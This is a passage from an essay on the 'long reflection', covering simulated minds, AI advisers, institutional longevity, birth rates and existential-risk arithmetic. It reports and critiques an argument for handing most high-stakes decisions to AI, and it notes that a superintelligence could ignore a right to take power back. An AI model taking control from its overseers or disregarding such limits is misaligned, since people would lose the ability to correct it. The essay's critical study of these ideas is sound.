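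Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion. The programmers could stop the project but not adjust its conclusions. He recognised that something in the future would horrify the judge whether that future was much better or much worse than the present. An American abolitionist from 1800 who could see the country in 2000, for example, might be glad that slavery had ended and still recoil from interracial marriage. Christiano's random questions have a similar limit. They can expose a program that wrongly predicts what a person would say today, but nobody can check its prediction of what that person would say after a thousand years of thought.

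Living people have no independent check on their moral conclusions either, but they can try out a conclusion on a small scale, live with it for a generation and go back if they hate it. The Americans of 1800 never had to accept the year 2000 all at once, because their children and grandchildren changed things bit by bit. Gradual change is a weaker safeguard than it looks, since a society could reach something terrible by steps that each seemed reasonable at the time, but it does at least give people many chances to stop.

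### What people would owe the copies

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) hold that a morally acceptable course of AI development must avoid both creating unaligned AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration. A copy of a human mind that is good enough to do moral philosophy is a strong candidate for such consideration. A thousand emulations that each think for 10,000 years would live ten million years in total, as many as 125,000 people who each reach eighty. If the emulations were miserable, the search for moral catastrophes would itself be a moral catastrophe, and running it a hundred times to test the answer would multiply the harm by a hundred. Somebody would also have to decide what happens to the emulations when they finish.

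Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this by having the AI predict people without creating anyone, as we can imagine a friend's reaction without creating a second friend. He admitted that this might make the predictions less accurate and bias them on particular questions, including which simulations are sentient. A more faithful copy would be easier to trust, but it would also be more likely to suffer.

A volunteer can consent to a brain scan, but the copy would have to spend centuries in the simulation and might soon change its mind. Everyone else would then have to live with the conclusions. Yudkowsky's AI would model billions of people without asking them, and a questioner in his paper objected that it could coerce anyone who disagreed with the majority. He replied that a collective decision could later give individuals complete control over their own lives, whereas a system that began with purely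 individual control could never become collective. During a long reflection among living people, later generations would also inherit a restraint they never agreed to, but they could argue about it and end it.

### AI that argues and people who judge

Some of these problems are smaller if machines supply the arguments and people still make the decisions, as MacAskill proposed in 2018. He now does some of his own work this way, and told Wiblin that ChatGPT Pro had helped him formalise parts of his saturation view using mathematics beyond his training. A mathematician can check the mathematics, but MacAskill still has to decide for himself whether variety is valuable in itself.

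*For A Deep Reflection* describes the same kind of help on a much larger scale. With superintelligent assistance, people might make more progress in a few years than they could alone in a thousand, so a "deep reflection" needn't be long. One reader replied that AI isn't good at genuinely creative thinking, so the work would go at human speed. That view of AI is hard to defend now that it can solve famous problems in mathematics, although ethics may require other talents.

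The human judges are a more serious bottleneck. Suppose AI systems produce a million years' worth of moral philosophy, and reading an argument takes 1% as long as inventing it. That leaves 10,000 years of reading. Ten thousand people could finish it in a year, but each would have read only a ten-thousandth of it. They would have to rely on summaries, probably written by AI, and whoever wrote the summaries could have more influence than the judges.

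People might also stop making moral judgements without deciding to. MacAskill expects them to hand over more and more decisions as they come to trust their AI advisers. At present, a few people in a few companies decide those advisers' character. MacAskill would like AI to help its users reflect and consider the consequences for others, without promoting any particular moral view. In 2018 he allowed for a gradual transfer of moral judgement to AI. This could be reasonable if people tested the AI's judgement at each stage, but it would look much the same from the outside if they had merely lost the habit of thinking.

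A deep reflection also has to come after superintelligence. It could delay the settlement of space until people had thought about it, but it could not delay superintelligence itself, which Ord wants to do.

MacAskill's more recent idea of viatopia, an intermediate state for society rather than a final one, doesn't specify how people should reflect. He told Wiblin that utopians have a bad record, because the ideal societies that philosophers describe soon start to look dystopian. The opposite approach, "protopianism", is to fix obvious problems one at a time, but this could miss a threat to civilisation as a whole. A long reflection could be one form of viatopia, but a society might also reach viatopia without postponing everything for centuries, if power was widely distributed and people could still change course.

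His model is the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, which locked in a process for deliberating rather than a particular outcome. The example is less reassuring than he intends, because the delegates also protected the import of slaves until 1808 and barred any amendment on the subject before then. Slavery ended only after a civil war. People who design a procedure for correcting moral errors will build some of their own errors into it, so they need to be able to change the procedure too.

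### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI. Bentham's Bulldog, who also wrote *For A Deep Reflection*, published the post in June in the newsletter of Forethought, while a visiting scholar there. Evolution didn't design humans to be good, but engineers can train AI for virtue. AI could also be far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with a period when technology changes too quickly for human governments.

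Bentham's Bulldog argues that advice alone would not be enough because people ignore moral advice. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. If a superintelligent AI told people that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously, most would probably not care. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over such an AI to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

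Under the proposal, people should have strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims before they hand over most decisions. Professional philosophers might judge whether it does philosophy better than the best humans. Its preferences should be stable but responsive to good reasons, and it should have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. An early handover should ideally include a legal way for people to take power back. Humans could also keep the solar system for themselves and let the AI decide what to do with the rest of the universe. MacAskill called it reckless to tell obedient machines to find out what is right and do it. This proposal differs because the AI would have to pass these tests first and keep revising its views afterwards.

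The chess comparison fails because ethics has no agreed way to check who is right. Overruling Carlsen would be silly because everyone can see that he wins. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that moral claims seem harder to verify than claims in many other fields, but thinks there is a decent chance that people will eventually build AI that can answer every difficult ethical question. A panel of philosophers could tell whether an AI argued well by the standards of 2026, but those standards may themselves be mistaken. Another suggestion is to act only when the leading companies' AI systems all agree. That would make it harder for one company to seize power, but the systems learn from many of the same texts, which weakens their agreement as evidence of truth.

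Much of the argument rests on guesses about value. Bentham's Bulldog supposes that a compromise among reasonable moral views would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without moral guidance, the expected result of human control, would achieve less than 10% of that. Human control would then achieve less than 1% of the possible value. On those numbers, a handover with a 2% chance of the best world and a 98% chance of a worthless one would be better than keeping people in charge. But if a failed handover could produce vast suffering, the gamble looks much worse.

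On lock-in, the blogger asks why human power that might later pass to AI should be safer than AI power that might later pass back to humans. One answer is that humans can hand over power whenever they like, but can then get it back only if the AI lets them. A legal right to take it back would do little if a superintelligence decided to ignore it. This is a good reason to wait, provided that humans don't lock in something terrible in the meantime.

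A successful long reflection would also remove two of the main reasons to hand over quickly. If people had slowed down dangerous technology, they would need to make fewer decisions at machine speed. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that human rule would disenfranchise the digital minds that will one day outnumber us, but a society that was still deliberating could postpone creating so many of them. His post is mainly about whether to hand over, not when, and he remarks that in 500 years "we'll either know if we've solved alignment or be dead". Someone could accept his whole case for an eventual handover and still want living people to spend those 500 years thinking first.

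In the table below, the mixed route is the one in which AI argues and people decide.

| Route | Speed | What people must solve first | How people catch errors | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people | 10,000 years of thought take 10,000 years | How to restrain dangerous technology and keep the debate alive for centuries | Open disagreement, small trials, and later generations who change their minds | Even a low annual risk adds up over so long a time |
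| Digital people | Ten years at 1,000 times human speed, plus the time it takes to build them | Brain emulation or reliable prediction of minds; decent treatment of the copies; a safe AI, if an AI acts on the result | Repeated runs, and a final yes or no from outside | A short wait, but with very powerful technology already in use |
| Mixed | Faster than people alone, but only as fast as the judges can follow | AI that argues honestly and stays under human control | Rival AI systems, proof checkers for the logic, and human judgement | A shorter wait than for living people alone, but with the dangers of advanced AI |

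## How people would deliberate, and whether the effort could last for generations

If living people do all the thinking themselves, 10,000 years of reflection will take about 400 generations. They will need some way of telling better moral views from worse ones, and Ord and MacAskill have different ideas about how to do this. People will also have to hand the work on to descendants who never volunteered for it. The best evidence on whether that can succeed is how long other human undertakings have lasted.

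### How better views would win

In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord told Dai that humanity has improved through a "very messy process" that included philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, and that it should carry on in much the same way. The British campaign against slavery was messy in this sense, because nobody planned the whole sequence. Quakers objected on religious grounds, former slaves published their life stories, and hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. After Parliament changed the law, children grew up without slavery and wondered how anyone had defended it.

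Ord trusts this process because of its record. He wrote in *Book Excerpt // The Long Reflection* (2020) that progress can be hard to see from year to year, but that persecution and intolerance have clearly declined over centuries. In *The Precipice* he calls truth "only one contributor" to an idea's success, though it contributes more where people encourage rigorous debate. A commenter on Dai's post added that people have different blind spots, so they can point out one another's errors. The commenter feared this would work less well if people left much of their thinking to AI, because a few very prolific sources would dominate the discussion.

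Another commenter thought there was much less progress to explain. Rich people in 2026 don't need slaves, because they have machines and can pay for servants, and public figures behave well because everyone is watching them. Most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it. If better behaviour comes from wealth and publicity, it may last only as long as they do. Ord could reply that wealth makes moral arguments easier to accept, but somebody still has to make them. Many historians think Britain abolished slavery in its colonies while the sugar plantations were still profitable.

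MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes a more deliberate design. As Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* explains, he borrows from John Stuart Mill the idea that liberty and free expression create a competition in which the best ideas win. Different societies would try different ways of living, some of them perhaps in charter cities, which have their own laws. Anyone could criticise these societies, and people could move fairly freely between them. MacAskill would also discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and prevent any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest. The competition is supposed to reward societies that people would choose to live in rather than those that can overwhelm their neighbours, so he doesn't count a high birth rate or fast economic growth as evidence that a society is morally better.

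But people often choose a country for its wages. Almost nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and many of them left a democracy, India, for a monarchy where they can't vote. Their choice is good evidence about pay there, but weak evidence about which system of government is better. Migration also doesn't reflect the interests of farm animals or of people who don't exist yet. And a society can attract migrants at another's expense. Suppose people in one country raise all the children, and people in a slightly more pleasant country raise none but welcome the other country's children when they grow up. The second country would attract more migrants, but without the first it would be empty within a lifetime.

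The limit on power also conflicts with free movement. If many people move to the most attractive country, it grows stronger, and eventually somebody has to stop them coming. Migration then no longer shows where people would like to live. MacAskill suggests that rules might be needed to stop any country becoming too populous, and compares them to antitrust law. But American law allows a company to become a monopoly by making a better product, and forbids only unfair ways of becoming one. A similar rule for countries would forbid conquest but let them admit as many willing immigrants as they liked.

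*On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, a 2022 post on the blog Crooked Timber, complains that MacAskill reduces political experiment to cultural and intellectual diversity. The only political experiment he mentions with approval is the charter cities that Deng Xiaoping set up in China, and he treats political violence as simply bad. The post agrees that the world needs peaceful people who challenge its norms, but doesn't accept that they are enough. MacAskill's design does offer more to people who want to argue or leave than to people who want to stay and fight for change, as strikers and protesters did. Ord's process has more room for them because it includes politics. But Ord says little about what would stop a powerful group from taking over the process, while MacAskill at least has a rule for that.

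### When to stop

The obvious time to end the long reflection is when people agree. In one version of MacAskill's good future, according to Reason, people use reason and evidence to agree on the best possible future and then promote it. If they never agree, they could compromise, perhaps by dividing resources or by giving control to whichever coalition wins a vote.

They would do better to settle the terms of this bargain before they start, while nobody knows which views will be popular at the end. The terms would still affect how people behaved. If every moral camp received an equal share, a camp with 5% of the population would have a strong reason never to agree with anyone. If shares depended on each camp's size, members would have a reason to raise large families.

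People could instead stop when new evidence and arguments no longer changed anyone's mind, since there would be little point in continuing. But this rule would be hard to apply, because overall opinion can stay the same while individuals change their minds. Suppose that out of every hundred people, sixty hold one view and forty hold another, and each year three people move in each direction. A poll would show the same result every year. Overall opinion can also change when individuals don't. If everyone kept the views they formed at twenty, but each generation formed different ones, the society's views would change completely without anyone changing their mind.

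People also stop changing their minds because they are bored, frightened or loyal. A rule that ended the reflection once people stopped changing their minds would therefore end it too early in a society that punished heresy. The rule would need a further check, such as whether people could still state the best argument against their own view and felt free to accept it.

A fixed deadline is simpler, but nobody can know the right one in advance. *why viatopia is important* describes MacAskill's later idea of a global constitutional convention that its members would extend whenever they found more questions they ought to consider. Each generation would then agree only to a fairly short delay. But every decision about an extension is a chance to stop too soon. If each generation has a 1% chance of ending the reflection by mistake, its chance of surviving 400 generations is less than 2%. If two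 generations in a row had to agree to end it, and their mistakes were independent, the risk of ending it by mistake over that period would fall from more than 98% to about 4%. Children inherit many of their parents' mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The reflection could also go on forever. At the end of *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Gloor worries in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that someone who keeps an open mind on everything may never reach a conclusion, so at some point they have to start forming convictions and defending them. If there is a moral truth, the right time to start is when they know enough to see it. Gloor thinks there probably is no moral truth, and therefore no single right time.

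### Whether a safe world would make people think worse

A tribe with foolish ideas about hunting goes hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt. If people gave up war, stopped economic growth and stayed on Earth, foolish ideas would do them less harm. The ideas that spread best might then be those that are fun to believe, make the believer look good, or encourage people to shun doubters, rather than those that are true. Critics of the long reflection give universities as an example, because an academic's career depends heavily on the opinion of colleagues. They also point to Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which shut out most of the world for two centuries and, the critics think, produced no great advance.

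In an economy that doesn't grow, people can become richer only if others become poorer, so they would put more effort into politics and use moral arguments to compete for wealth. Someone who tries to prove that their own group deserves a larger share has already settled on the conclusion. A ban on lying wouldn't help much, because people can honestly mislead themselves. For example, a researcher can keep repeating an analysis until it gives the popular answer.

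The evidence for this objection is mixed. Tokugawa Japan had good mathematicians, and in 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated on a patient under general anaesthesia, four decades before surgeons in Boston did. But the shoguns' rigid system of hereditary ranks survived two centuries of peace, even though people had plenty of time to question it. Japan abolished it only after foreign warships had forced the country open.

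People also learn little about ethics from competition. Rome won wars for centuries while it kept slaves, and slave traders made a great deal of money. People who misjudge what works can lose wars or money, but slavery worked for those who profited from it. Pure mathematicians make steady progress without military or commercial competition because they can check one another's proofs. Ethics has few checks of that kind, whether or not the economy is growing. The objection is more convincing as a point about habits. People who build bridges have to face unwelcome facts, and a society that admires them may be more willing to face unwelcome moral arguments.

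Ord's looser design would leave most of these habits alone. He would postpone only radical technologies, so firms could still go bankrupt and engineers could still find out they were wrong. The objection has little force against him for the first few centuries, but it becomes stronger later because growth can't continue for long on one planet. An economy that grew by 2% a year would be about 400 million times larger after 1,000 years. Even with the loosest rules, people would probably spend most of a 10,000-year reflection with very little growth. Confucius and Socrates did good moral philosophy in economies like that, but conquest was also one of the main ways to get rich in them.

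Stocker doubts that philosophers can do their work apart from practical life. His example is the historian Thucydides, who wanted to write a work for all time but could write it only because he lived in a particular place during a particular war. Stocker suggests that if a philosopher's circumstances explain the weaknesses of a great work, they may explain its strengths too. This is a good reason not to isolate philosophers from society. It is a weaker objection to Ord, whose philosophers would live among people with ordinary practical concerns and would presumably share some of them.

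Gloor imagines one person thinking in an ideal retreat while the outside world is on pause, and asks what would happen to that person's values if nothing were urgently wrong. Many altruists commit to a cause out of something like desperation, because there are so many terrible problems and so little time. In the retreat, moral thought might feel "more like writing that novel you've always wanted to write". He lists this as a change people have to make up their minds about, not as a pitfall. Someone who isn't desperate may judge more fairly, or may forget how bad suffering is. Similarly, people who no longer had to compete for status might think more honestly, or might adopt extreme values they could never live by.

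In Ord's version, people would start with many urgent problems, including poverty, disease and factory farming. If they solved them all in the first 300 years of a 10,000-year reflection, everyone who took part in the remaining 9,700 years would know of great suffering only from books.

### Dai's Long Self-Correction

Dai proposed his Long Self-Correction because he believes humans are too flawed at present to build or oversee powerful AI, or to serve as the model for its values, and that more time to think would not be enough to change this. He lists eight flaws:

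1. People have no workable moral theory. Judging acts by their consequences, by duties or by the agent's virtues leads to serious problems in each case.
2. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
3. They don't realise how bad at these they are.
4. Everyday morality is largely a competition for status, and in most places careful thought earns little of it.
5. People want power and rank, which some can gain only if others lose, and they rarely discuss this when they plan for the future.
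6. Flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments easily lead them astray.
7. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it.
8. They don't see how deep their flaws go or how these combine with the dangers of AI, so they put too much faith in partial solutions.

Dai chose flaws he thinks would be hard to fix even if AI helped or humans were more intelligent. Several of them make correction harder. People who overestimate their own philosophical ability won't try to improve it, and those who do try may lose status.

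A simple model with invented figures shows why extra time might not be enough unless people also get better at correcting their moral errors. Suppose a society starts with 100 serious moral errors, and each generation corrects a tenth of the existing errors and adds five new ones. There will be about 67 errors after ten generations and 51 after forty, and the number will never fall below 50. Forty generations take about 1,000 years, so another 9,000 years would achieve almost nothing. If people learned to correct a fifth of their errors in each generation, the number would eventually settle at 25.

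One of Dai's examples of overconfidence is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism and went to prison for fraud. A commenter objected that FTX looked more like fraud and bad incentives than bad philosophy. The same commenter suspected that philosophers have low status because a culture that admired theorists above everyone else might not get much done, and thought the real obstacle was humanity's poor record of large-scale cooperation, which Dai mentions only in passing. Another commenter wanted to prevent irreversible mistakes and leave the rest to trial and error.

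Ord said he would endorse both the Long Self-Correction and the Long Reflection, and saw them as parts of the same thing. But he wasn't sure how to give meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. That doubt is reasonable, because there is nobody better to compare them with. Dai's hope rests on people having "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" anyway. He wants to protect the conditions in which they did so, but doesn't promise that it will work.

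Their dispute over whether security must come first is partly about what counts as a threat to security. Dai includes mistakes in thinking, because a wrong view that humanity could never escape would destroy its potential as permanently as extinction. He is right that nobody can be fully secure against such mistakes until most of the self-correction is complete. But that is no reason to delay defences against other dangers such as nuclear war, which would end either a self-correction or a long reflection if it broke out partway through.

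If the reflection had no formal structure, as Ord prefers, nobody could write early mistakes into an official procedure. But the flaws Dai describes are in the people, who would bring them to an informal discussion too.

### Telling progress from value drift

Value drift is change in a society's values that doesn't come from better reasons or evidence. People living through it may well think they are making progress. A commenter on Dai's post compares moral reflection to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. Someone works for a hundred years, finds two small factors and thinks the job is done. If a friend suggests another factor, they can divide by it and see that it works. But if the friend hypnotises them into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, they will also feel that they have learned something.

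When a claim is about numbers, anyone can expose the hypnotist by multiplying the factors together, but there is no such test for moral views. The commenter wondered whether to treat it as a warning if nearly everyone came to favour something that people in 2026 would hate. But past civilisations that bound themselves to their own values in this way would have kept the rule that wives must obey their husbands. The idea therefore works better as a reason to investigate than as a veto. People could examine any sudden change, ask who benefited from it, and check whether its supporters could answer the old arguments or had only forgotten them.

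A reflecting society might be especially likely to come to love waiting. Its children would learn that restraint had saved the world, and its most admired citizens would be those who had upheld it. Stocker warns that philosophers in a long reflection might blindly defend their own society, just as Aristotle defended the slavery on which his depended. Their descendants could come to think that leaving Earth was wicked without ever having heard a new argument against it. People would then have given up the choice they had meant to keep open. MacAskill's demand for diversity would help here, because people would be less likely to forget why anyone had wanted to leave if some societies were still impatient to go.

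### How long institutions last

A long reflection of 10,000 years would have to outlast almost any state, since states seldom last even 500. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (Washington State University, 2023) describes a study in which the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues examined 324 premodern states from a period of five thousand years, using methods for studying death in ageing humans. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for its first two centuries but then levelled off, so a few states lasted much longer than the rest. Chinese dynasties of the past two thousand years lasted at most about 300 years, so it would take at least 34 in a row to fill 10,000 years.

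Droughts and invasions often ended these states, but the researchers think such shocks were fatal mainly to societies that were already weak. Possible causes of this weakness include environmental damage and growing inequality, both of which could affect a society in the middle of a long reflection. Some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer. According to Tim Lenton, one of the researchers, "they had to reinvent themselves in the process".

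A world government would have no rivals to conquer it, but it still might not last. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of farming states in the Old World. About 30% of the simulated states collapse from within, as more people compete for elite positions than there are positions to fill, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires have few neighbours strong enough to annex them, but they last no longer than one would otherwise expect, and all of them eventually collapse from within. A modern world government wouldn't depend on peasant farming, so the model suggests a risk but doesn't predict how long such a government would last.

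Constitutions are even shorter-lived than states. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, found that constitutions since 1789 stayed in force for an average of about 15 years before a government suspended or replaced them, and half lasted no more than about eight. Another version of the paper gives an average of 17 years. Brian Christopher Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, cites a predicted lifespan of 19 years for constitutions worldwide, but found large regional differences. The average was 43 years in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

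Thomas Jefferson would not have minded these averages. He thought no generation should bind the next, and once calculated that a constitution should expire after 19 years. Elkins and colleagues disagree, because they think people need time to learn a constitution's rules before they can act together against a ruler who breaks them. People in a long reflection would also need time to learn its rules, because they can't defend a limit on dangerous technology if they don't know where it lies.

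Some constitutions last for generations, but by 2014 only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached the age of 100, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), although many of the others were too young to have done so. Ginsburg and Melton credited the survival of Norway's constitution, then 200 years old, mainly to how easily Norwegians can change it. When they adopted it in 1814, it barred Jews from the country, and parliament removed the ban in 1851. A long reflection should allow that kind of correction. But the content of a rule against settling other stars has to stay the same, and if people can easily amend the rule, they can easily abolish it.

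Religious bodies have done better. Economists found that Benedictine abbeys in southern Germany and German-speaking Switzerland lasted almost 500 years on average, and that only about a quarter closed because of internal failures. The Catholic Church is nearly 2,000 years old, and the Buddhist monastic order has lasted about 2,400 years.

| Undertaking | How long it has lasted | Number in a row to fill 10,000 years |
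|---|---|---|
| National constitution | 19 years (predicted average) | About 530 |
| Chinese dynasty | About 300 years (upper limit) | At least 34 |
| Benedictine abbey | Almost 500 years (average in one region) | A little over 20 |
| Catholic Church | Nearly 2,000 years so far | More than 5 |
| Buddhist monastic order | About 2,400 years so far | More than 4 |

The last two have lasted unusually long, and hundreds of religions have disappeared. Religious bodies also tend to last by treating their most important questions as settled. The Church came to reject slavery after tolerating it for most of its history, but it didn't reopen the question of whether God exists. People in a long reflection would have to be as loyal as monks to a project whose central questions stayed open.

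### Carrying knowledge forward

*Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement?* (Haqq-Misra, 2018) compares projects that have lasted decades, centuries and millennia. Oxford and the University of Bologna have taught students for nearly a thousand years, and Chinese families have kept up the genealogy of Confucius for 2,500 years. But Haqq-Misra finds few if any projects that have kept adding to human knowledge for more than a millennium. He thinks success over such periods depends less on setting a completion date than on passing the work from each generation to the next.

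The Ise shrine in Japan is a good example of a project that has lasted for generations. Since 690, carpenters have rebuilt its main wooden buildings about every twenty years, on an empty plot next to the old ones. A carpenter might help as an apprentice at 25, do skilled work at 45 and supervise at 65, so on this schedule each rebuilding includes people who have done it before. Civil wars stopped the rebuilding for more than a century, and when it resumed, people had to rely partly on records. Historians think that some details have changed. Still, the 62nd rebuilding took place in 2013, and the next is due in 2033.

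The carpenters at Ise try to make the same thing every time. People in a long reflection would need to preserve arguments while remaining free to reject them, which is closer to what rabbis have done with Jewish law. The Mishnah, a collection they compiled about 1,800 years ago, records losing opinions as well as winning ones. The rabbis explained in it that a later court might want to rely on a losing opinion. A long reflection could copy both practices. For example, people might have to argue the case for the restraint from the beginning every twenty years, with some of the ablest speakers opposing it.

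Mathematics may be an exception to Haqq-Misra's rule, although no single organisation has kept it going. Scholars translated Euclid's work from Greek into Arabic and from Arabic into Latin, and added to it, while the states that had supported them rose and fell. This is some of the best evidence for Ord's view that the thinking doesn't need a formal structure. But while a tradition can survive in one country after it dies out in another, the restraint has to hold everywhere at once, and a lapse of a few decades in one powerful country could end it.

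Stocker suggests that longer lives might help, because people would be more willing to wait for an answer they expected to hear. If everyone lived for 1,000 years, a 10,000-year project would span only ten lifetimes. But he points out that whether to extend human life that far is itself a question for the long reflection. With longer lives, societies might also correct errors more slowly, if they change their minds partly because older people die.

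### Enough children to continue

A reflection lasting many generations also depends on people having enough children. In countries where few children die, women need to have about 2.1 each to keep the population steady. At 1.6, roughly the American rate, each generation is about 76% as large as the one before. After ten generations, or 250 years, a population of eight billion would have shrunk to a little over half a billion. If nothing changed, the last person would die after about 2,100 years, with nearly four-fifths of a 10,000-year reflection remaining.

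A rate slightly above 2.1 causes the opposite problem. At 2.2 births per woman, the population would grow more than a hundred-million-fold in 400 generations, far beyond what Earth could support. To stay within a factor of ten of its starting size for that long, humanity would have to average between about 2.09 and 2.11. People needn't stay in this range every generation, since a few centuries of decline could follow a few of growth. But they would have to notice each trend and reverse it, and no government has yet found a reliable and humane way to raise a low birth rate for long.

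A population decline might also reverse itself, because groups that have many children become a larger share of the population. Suppose 99% of people average 1.6 births per woman and the other 1% average three. If all the children stay in their parents' group and have as many children as their parents did, the small group will be in the majority within 200 years. Some children would leave, so it would take longer. But the population would recover through the families that kept the most children in their group, and these might be the families that least encouraged them to question what they had learned at home. After a few centuries, most of the people with a say in the reflection could be descendants of people who had not wanted to take part in it.

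## How low the risk must be kept

Even with good institutions and enough children, a war or an engineered plague could end the long reflection partway through. For it to last 10,000 years, humanity has to avoid an existential catastrophe in every one of those years.

### The arithmetic of survival

Let r be the annual risk, the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. Humanity's chance of getting through one year is 1 − r. To get through two it has to survive the first and then the second, so the chance is (1 − r) × (1 − r). If r never changes, the general rule is:

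Chance of surviving T years = (1 − r)^T

When r is small, this is almost exactly e^(−rT), so only the product of r and T matters. A wait ten times as long is equally safe if the annual risk is a tenth as high.

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. If every century carried that risk, humanity's chance of lasting 1,000 years would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be (5/6)^100, or about one in 80 million.

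| Annual risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 550 (one in six per century) | 16% | About 1 in 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99% |

A 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years requires an annual risk of about one in a million, roughly 1,800 times lower than in the top row.

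Ord's estimate covered a single century, which he thinks is unusually dangerous, so the top row isn't his forecast. He offered his numbers only to show "the right order of magnitude", a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* repeats. He returned to them in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. The book had put the risk over 100 years at 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 from pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. By 2024 he thought the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, while the other two had no clear direction. None of the figures had "moved that far", and he didn't give a new total.

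Even his smallest figures are too high for a long reflection. If nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe each century, the chance over 10,000 years would be about 10%, ten times what the 99% target allows for all dangers together. A pandemic risk of 1 in 30 per century would leave humanity only a 3% chance of surviving those 10,000 years without such a catastrophe.

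### Dangers that build up and dangers that wait

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates two kinds of risk. A state risk grows with the time people spend in some condition. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch brings another chance of a false alarm. A transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another, and people run it once. The obvious example is building the first superintelligence. Hurrying doesn't necessarily reduce a transition risk. In Bostrom's example, running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

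A long wait increases state risks but postpones transition risks. On Ord's figures, if a halt removed the one-in-ten risk from AI and left every other danger unchanged, the risk per century would fall from about 17% to about 7%. At those rates, humanity's chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise from 16% to 46%, but its chance of lasting 10,000 would still be only about 1 in 2,200.

People would also still face the risk of the transition to superintelligence at the end, if they decided to go ahead with it, so waiting makes sense only if the risk from everything else is very low. Suppose that building superintelligence now would carry a 10% risk and that success would end every other existential risk, but that people could wait 1,000 years and build it more safely. At an annual risk of one in 10,000, the wait itself would carry a risk of nearly 10%, so it would improve their overall chances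 only if it cut the risk of the transition to about half a percent. At an annual risk of one in a million, cutting the risk of the transition from 10% to 9.9% would be enough.

### Low risk and falling risk

Any constant risk, however low, eventually brings a catastrophe, but a risk that keeps falling may not. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century and then halves every century, to 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. These risks never add up to more than 20%, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%.

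The risk has to fall fast enough. If the risk in each century is 10% divided by the century's number, it goes 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. That series starts in much the same way, but its sum grows without limit.

| Risk per century | Surviving 10 centuries | Surviving 100 centuries | Surviving 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10%, halving each century | 81% | 81% | 81% |
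| 10% divided by the number of the century | 74% | 59% | 47% |

For the first 2,000 years people would be better off with the constant 1%, and after that with the risk that halves.

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the general condition in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). If the annual risks over all future time add up to X, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X), which is above zero only if X is finite. A risk that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, doesn't fall fast enough to keep X finite.

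A reflection with an end date would not need the risk to keep falling. If the risk stayed at one in a million a year, humanity would have a 99% chance of reaching year 10,000. But the reflection is meant to choose a future that might last a billion years, and at that rate humanity would last only another million years on average, so the risk would have to start falling again at some point.

### The risk from nature

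The total risk can't fall below the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes unless people learn to defend themselves against them. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high that natural risk could be. It bases the estimate on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, rather than adding up the known dangers, because any list might leave something out. If nature had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had about one chance in a million of surviving this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 we would have had one chance in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, this second limit drops to 1 in 870,000.

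Over 10,000 years, those three rates would give extinction risks of about 50%, 11% and just over 1%. These are upper bounds, not estimates. Ord's estimate of all natural existential risk is one in 10,000 per century, as reported in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). That is one in a million per year, or 1% over 10,000 years, which is all the risk that a 99% chance of survival allows. If he is right, achieving that 99% would require people to eliminate every human-made danger or reduce the natural ones as well.

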